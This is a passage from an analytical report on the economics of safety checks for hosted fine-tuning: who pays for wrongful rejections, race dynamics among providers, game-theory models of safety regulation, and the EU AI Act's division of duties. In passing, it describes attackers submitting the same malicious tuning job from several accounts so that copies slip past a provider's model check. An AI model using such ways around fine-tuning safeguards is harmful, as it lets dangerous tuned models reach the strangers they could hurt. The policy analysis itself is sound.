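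With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance falls to 60 percent. If enmity is 0.2 or lower, the leader can be completely safe. The paper also finds that extra teams can increase the danger, and that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities.

Hosted fine-tuning resembles this race only loosely. Many providers can share the market, so a company can lose some customers to a rival without losing everything, which weakens the pressure to cut safety. But a disaster in the model ruins every team, including the one that caused it, whereas a wrongful release mostly hurts strangers. Cutting safety is therefore more attractive to providers than it is to teams in the model. The finding about information concerns knowledge of rivals' capabilities, not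 their precautions, so it shouldn't count against publishing rejection rates.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) fits the situation better. It treats safety as a problem of collective action, in which every company might prefer that all be careful but fears being careful alone. The authors argue that companies are more likely to cooperate when:

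- they trust one another to be careful
- they gain a lot if all are careful
- they lose little by being careful while a rival isn't
- they gain little by being the only one to cut corners
- they all suffer if nobody is careful

Tuning providers meet some of these conditions. If OpenAI is right that few uses still require fine-tuning, a strict provider has little business to lose. A widely reported crime committed with one company's tuned model could also lead to stricter rules for all of them. Trust is harder to establish because no provider can see how strict the others are. The paper recommends joint research and more outside oversight, and an independent body could do both by giving every provider the same test jobs and comparing the results.

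### How to tell competition from other causes

Light checks have several possible causes, and each should leave different traces:

| Cause | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Competition | A provider loosens its check after a rival enters the market or rejected customers leave |
| Freely available weights | One company checks closed models strictly and open models lightly |
| Technical design | Ready-made tuning jobs get checks, while services that run the customer's own training code don't |
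| Privacy | The check is lighter for customers who choose not to have their data stored |
| Low estimated risk | The provider cuts the check after its own tests find few dangerous models |

Amazon's error message mentions only Anthropic's terms, which is a hint about the second row. If Amazon applied no similar test to the open models it tunes, competition would be a poor explanation for the difference, because it faces the same rivals in both cases.

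Researchers could learn more by submitting the same harmless and harmful datasets to several providers, ideally for the same open model. They would need permission, because both Thinking Machines and Together AI restrict the use of their services for benchmarking. A single round of tests would show only which providers' checks are lighter. To link the differences to competition, the researchers would have to run the test before and after a rival entered the market. Tinker's launch would have been a good opportunity, but customers' posts from that period can't show whether rejection rates at OpenAI went up or down.

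The most important premise is that failed checks drive customers away, and OpenAI could test it with records it presumably already has. When its refusal test broke down in February 2026, jobs failed for reasons unrelated to the customers' data, which is close to a random experiment. OpenAI could compare the later spending of customers whose jobs failed that day with that of customers whose jobs had finished the day before. The difference would show how much business OpenAI loses when a check fails, at least when the log shows customers that the fault was OpenAI's. Customers told that their data is unsafe may well be angrier and quicker to leave.

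## Who pays for strict checks?

Microsoft says it doesn't charge customers for a job that fails the data screen, or for the training run if the finished model fails the model check. OpenAI seems to do much the same, though its written rules don't cover every case. But the training fee is usually a small part of what a rejection costs, and the customer bears most of the rest.

### The bill

OpenAI's support AI said the company never took $500 from the customer whose programming-language data it had mistakenly flagged for harassment, because the fine-tuning job had failed. Before learning this, the customer had demanded a refund, a free run or a working model in *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, and mentioned having spent about $35,000 with OpenAI in the past year.

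The customer also wrote that OpenAI had falsely flagged earlier jobs several times, but that this hadn't seemed worth complaining about when a run cost $5. Rejections of small jobs may therefore rarely be reported on the forum.

OpenAI's clearest written rule covers reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a model tries out answers and learns from a grader's scores. Under the company's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*, customers pay $100 an hour to train o4-mini, a reasoning model, but nothing for time in the queue or for either safety check. In the guide's example, a job takes six hours, including 20 minutes for the data screen and 30 minutes for the model check, and the customer pays $400 for the four hours of training.

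The guide doesn't cover a model that finishes training and then fails the check. OpenAI charges when training "completes successfully," so the customer might still owe the $400. But the company also promises to charge only for work that customers keep in their model or choose to abandon, and a customer with a blocked model has done neither. The support AI's answer supports the view that the customer wouldn't owe the money, but it was one automated reply about one job, which may have been ordinary supervised tuning that OpenAI bills by the token.

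Customers don't pay for training work that OpenAI loses through its own error. In the guide's second example, a job trains for three hours, crashes, and falls back to a checkpoint from the end of the second hour, so the customer pays $200 instead of $300. A customer whose model was held up by a broken safety test, as in February 2026, could reasonably ask for the same treatment.

Some hosts are less generous and charge for unfinished jobs. E2E Networks, a cloud company, charges for computing up to the moment a job fails. Together AI charges customers who cancel a job for the completed steps and refunds the rest, according to *Understanding refunds when canceling fine-tuning jobs*. Neither rule mentions safety checks, so customers should ask how a failed check is billed before they start a large job.

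### A ledger for one rejected job

The ledger below is for an honest customer whose $120 job fails the model check. Apart from the training fee, the cost of the test and the $47 hourly wage, which come from earlier examples, the quantities are assumptions:

- The customer spent five minutes on each of 500 training examples.
- Investigating the rejection takes the customer ten hours, and answering the complaint takes the provider half an hour.
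- The tuned model would have earned the customer $60 a day.

A customer whose model fails a check might rewrite 50 examples and get a model through a week late, or might give up and lose 40 days of earnings. A GPT-4.1 model approved on December 5, 2026, could run on OpenAI's service for 40 days before the shutdown on January 14, 2027. OpenAI has now confirmed that date, after giving three months' notice instead of the usual six.

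| Item | Fixed in a week | Abandoned | Who pays after a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | $120 | $120 | Provider |
| Safety test | $21 | $21 | Provider |
| Support staff | $24 | $24 | Provider |
| Data preparation | $196 | $1,958 | Customer |
| Investigating the rejection | $470 | $470 | Customer |
| Lost earnings | $420 | $2,400 | Customer |
| Total | $1,251 | $4,993 | |

The refund covers about 10 percent of the cost if the customer fixes the job and 2 percent if the customer gives up, so a provider that counts only the refund will block too many models.

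The largest uncertainty is whether the customer can reuse the data with another company's model, in which case the $1,958 isn't lost. But a customer whose product would have earned money for years would lose far more than 40 days of earnings. The ledger also leaves out the provider's own loss if the customer never comes back.

### Who pays in the end

Economists use the term "incidence" for who ends up bearing a cost, as distinct from who pays it first. A provider that refunds rejected customers can recover the money by raising its prices, so other customers may end up paying for the refunds.

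In the earlier example with 10,000 jobs, 50 of them malicious, the check blocked 128. Testing every job at $20.80 each costs $208,000, and refunds and support for the blocked jobs add about $18,000. Spread over the 9,872 jobs that pass, the total comes to about $23 per job, or 19 percent of the price of a $120 job. Refunds and support account for less than $2 of the $23.

Customers may also pass the cost on to their own clients. In *Tracking the finetuning cost*, a developer asks how to find the exact cost of a tuning job so they can charge it to clients. A developer who also bills clients for preparing data could pass on most of the costs, as long as the clients accept the charges.

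Customers who can switch pay less of the cost, because a provider that raises its price too far will lose them. They can move to an open model, but keeping the same model at another provider is harder. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after March 31, 2026, so a company that OpenAI rejected in April couldn't have moved its GPT-4o project to Microsoft unless it was already a tuning customer there.

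Strict checks also burden small companies more than large ones. In the abandoned version of the ledger, preparing the data and investigating the rejection take about 52 hours. That is nearly two-thirds of a week's work for a company of two people and about 0.1 percent for a company of 1,000. A large company is also more likely to have its own machines and an account representative to call.

Researchers often have no product to lose, but, like the academic with the political tweets, they can't easily change their data without changing the study. When such a study fails, everyone who would have used the result loses out too.

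The people who gain most from a strict check usually pay nothing for it. In the same example, the check prevents $28 million of harm, most of it to strangers, and wrongly rejects 100 honest customers, costing them $5,000 each. It prevents an average of $280,000 of harm per wrongful rejection. The strangers might gladly pay for that protection, but they don't know they are the ones who would be harmed, and they have no contract with the provider.

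### A model of bargaining

*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) analyzes how the maker of a general-purpose model and a specialist firm that adapts it divide the revenue. The two first agree that the maker gets a share δ and the specialist keeps 1 − δ. The maker then brings the model to some level of performance, and the specialist improves it further.

In the simplest version, revenue equals the final performance, and each side's cost rises with the square of its improvement. With cost coefficients c₀ for the maker and c₁ for the specialist, their improvements are:

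maker: δ / (2c₀)

specialist: (1 − δ) / (2c₁)

Each side stops adding effort when more would cost it more than its share of the extra revenue. A specialist with no share would make no improvements, so even a maker that could dictate the terms would sometimes leave the specialist some of the revenue. If the specialist's cost coefficient is half the maker's, the maker earns most by keeping two-thirds of the revenue.

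The specialist can also refuse the deal. Laufer and colleagues divide specialists into three groups: contributors improve the model, free-riders sell it unchanged, and abstainers make no deal. A strict safety check could turn a contributor into an abstainer, as happened with the customer who gave up on the therapy assistant.

The paper doesn't include safety checks, but its formulas can show who would bear the cost of one. With both coefficients at 1 and an even split, each side earns 0.1875. Now let rejections cost the specialist 0.1 on average, and let the maker give up just enough revenue to keep the specialist from leaving. The outcome depends on what the specialist could earn elsewhere, for instance with an open model:

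| Specialist's earnings elsewhere | Specialist's new share | Specialist's loss | Maker's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.100 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 55% | 0.088 | 0.014 |
| 0.14 | 80% | 0.048 | 0.098 |

A specialist with no alternative bears the whole cost, while one with a good alternative shifts most of it to the maker. In the last two rows, the losses total more than 0.1 because the new split leads the maker to do too little of the work and the specialist too much.

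The model best fits large customers with negotiated contracts, because most tuning customers pay a list price. It also leaves out the public. Laufer and colleagues note that a full account of social welfare would have to weigh the interests of consumers and other outsiders against those of the two firms.

### How a weak safety rule can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) adds safety and a regulator to the same researchers' earlier analysis. The regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for the maker, the specialist or both. The maker then builds in some safety, and the specialist can add more. In the simplest version, revenue depends only on the final level of safety.

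The table applies the paper's formulas to a case with equal costs and an even split of revenue:

| Minimum safety | Maker builds in | Final safety | Maker earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the maker, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

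A minimum safety level of 0.49 takes away nearly all of the specialist's profit, even though the final product would be safer than that without any rule. The maker knows that the specialist will have to reach 0.49 alone if necessary, so it stops investing in safety and still collects half the revenue. The product ends up slightly less safe than it would have been without the rule.

With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist makes the product less safe, by as much as a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that every game of this type in which the two sides share the revenue has such a minimum. The effect disappears once the minimum is at least as high as the safety the firms would have chosen without a rule.

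A strict rule for the specialist alone produces a safe product, but the specialist earns nothing. When the rule binds both sides, the product is equally safe and both earn more than they would with no rule. They couldn't reach this result by agreement alone, because the specialist moves last and would gain by doing less than it promised.

The researchers also ran a numerical example with three specialists in which firms invest in both safety and performance. A rule for the specialists alone lowered safety in two of the three fields, while a rule for the maker alone raised it slightly in all three. Rules for both kept that gain, made the least safe product safer still, and avoided the losses caused by regulating the specialists alone.

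Hosted fine-tuning differs from the economic model in two ways. The provider tests the finished product, which gives it a control that the maker in the economic model doesn't have. Customers in the economic model pay more for a safer product, whereas much of the harm from a fine-tuned model falls on people who never bought it. The warning still applies to laws that would hold only the fine-tuning customer responsible. Such laws would give providers less reason to build models whose refusals survive fine-tuning, and customers would pay for the repairs.

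### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act imposes one set of duties on makers of general-purpose models and another on providers of high-risk systems, such as tools that rank job applicants.

A customer who fine-tunes a model rarely takes on the duties of the model's maker. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. For a hypothetical model trained on 10 trillion tokens, the customer would need to train on more than 3.3 trillion, which would cost about $83 million at OpenAI's price for GPT-4.1. Even then, the customer would have to document only its own changes, although it would have further duties if the model were a systemic-risk model.

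Neither the act nor the Commission's guidelines specify who is responsible for smaller changes. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers that the duties stay with the original provider unless the customer sells the tuned model under its own name. But the firm also advises providers to shift the costs by contract. Providers can require customers to report their changes, pay for updating the documentation, and cover any fines caused by their breaches. The customer would then pay much of the cost, although the provider would still have the legal duty.

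The European Commission has been able to fine model makers since August 2, 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and plans to use its formal powers when these talks fail.

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on one, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) gives the example of a company that uses a general-purpose chat system to build a tool for ranking job applicants. The company takes on the provider's duties because of the new purpose, even if it never changes the model's weights.

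Since a July 2026 amendment, Article 25 has specified the help that the original provider owes the new one, including technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A customer with a hiring tool might learn more about a model's weaknesses this way than from a rejection notice.

However, the original provider can avoid this duty by stating clearly that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The customer then pays to find the weaknesses. The provider may still have some obligations, because another paragraph requires suppliers of AI models to agree in writing on the help they will give the maker of a high-risk system.

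A provider's first safety assessment of a high-risk system also affects later costs. Schnurr points out that a broad assessment can cover changes that customers are likely to make, while a narrow one leaves customers to pay for a new assessment each time they make such a change. General-purpose systems usually have no such assessment, which makes it harder to tell when a customer's changes trigger new duties.

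The EU AI Act resembles the two-sided rule in the model by Laufer and colleagues, but the two sides' duties start at different times. The rules for model makers already apply. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives a start date of December 2, 2027 for the duties on high-risk uses such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for those on safety components in products. A tuned model that only sorts support tickets will probably never fall under the high-risk rules. The act doesn't specify who should compensate an honest customer after a wrongful rejection.

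### Ways to move the cost

Refunds are the easiest remedy. OpenAI could remove much of the uncertainty by stating in its billing guide that customers don't pay for a finished model that the check blocks. But refunds also help attackers. Under Microsoft's rule, someone who submits the same malicious job from three accounts pays only for the copies that pass. Limiting refunds per account would make repeated attempts more expensive without hurting customers whose models fail once or twice.

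Full compensation would create a worse problem, because the provider can't tell which of the 128 blocked jobs came from honest customers. Paying $5,000 for each job would cost $640,000, of which $140,000 would go to attackers. It would add about $65 to the price of every job that passes and attract people who submit jobs they expect to fail.

A retest credit would entitle a rejected customer to a second check without retraining. Repeating one of OpenAI's 13 categories would cost about $1.60 in the worked example, so retesting all 128 blocked jobs would cost around $205 if each had failed a single category. But each dangerous model that passes the second time could do $1 million of harm, so providers should reserve automatic credits for cases with evidence of a fault. The customer in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* would have had a strong claim, because an identical job had passed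 before.

Providers could let customers pay extra for review by a person. OpenAI already adds 10 percent to the price of certain newer models when a customer needs data processed in a particular region. The same surcharge on a $120 tuning job would be $12, enough for 15 minutes of a reviewer's time.

But unlike regional processing, a false alarm isn't something the customer chooses. A review fee would also be harder for a student to pay than for a large company. Refunding the fee when an appeal succeeds would solve much of this while still discouraging hopeless appeals. Reading a whole file of 900 examples costs about $118, so the provider would have to subsidize long reviews or charge more for them.

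Shared test suites would lower the cost for providers, especially small ones. In the earlier estimate, writing the test questions cost a provider with 1,000 jobs $61 a job. If four providers of that size split the work, each would pay about $15 a job. An attacker who learns to pass one provider's test could pass all four, but the providers could reduce this risk by rotating the questions and each keeping some of its own. There is also a good case for paying for the shared part with public money, since strangers receive much of the benefit.

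A common legal minimum would stop a provider from winning customers by skipping the check. All providers would bear the cost, and they could pass more of it on to customers, who could no longer avoid it by switching providers. Customers could still avoid it by running open models themselves. Lawmakers would have to set the minimum above the level providers already reach and apply it to the original model as well as the tuned one, or the law could backfire in the way Laufer and colleagues describe.

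Lawmakers would also have to decide what to require of small companies. The July 2026 amendment extended the AI Act's existing relief for small and medium-sized firms to somewhat larger ones, according to Mayer Brown. If a similar exemption covered safety checks on tuned models, small providers would save money, but the people their models might harm would bear more of the risk. Giving small providers free access to a shared test would protect those people better and would cost little, at $15 a job or less.
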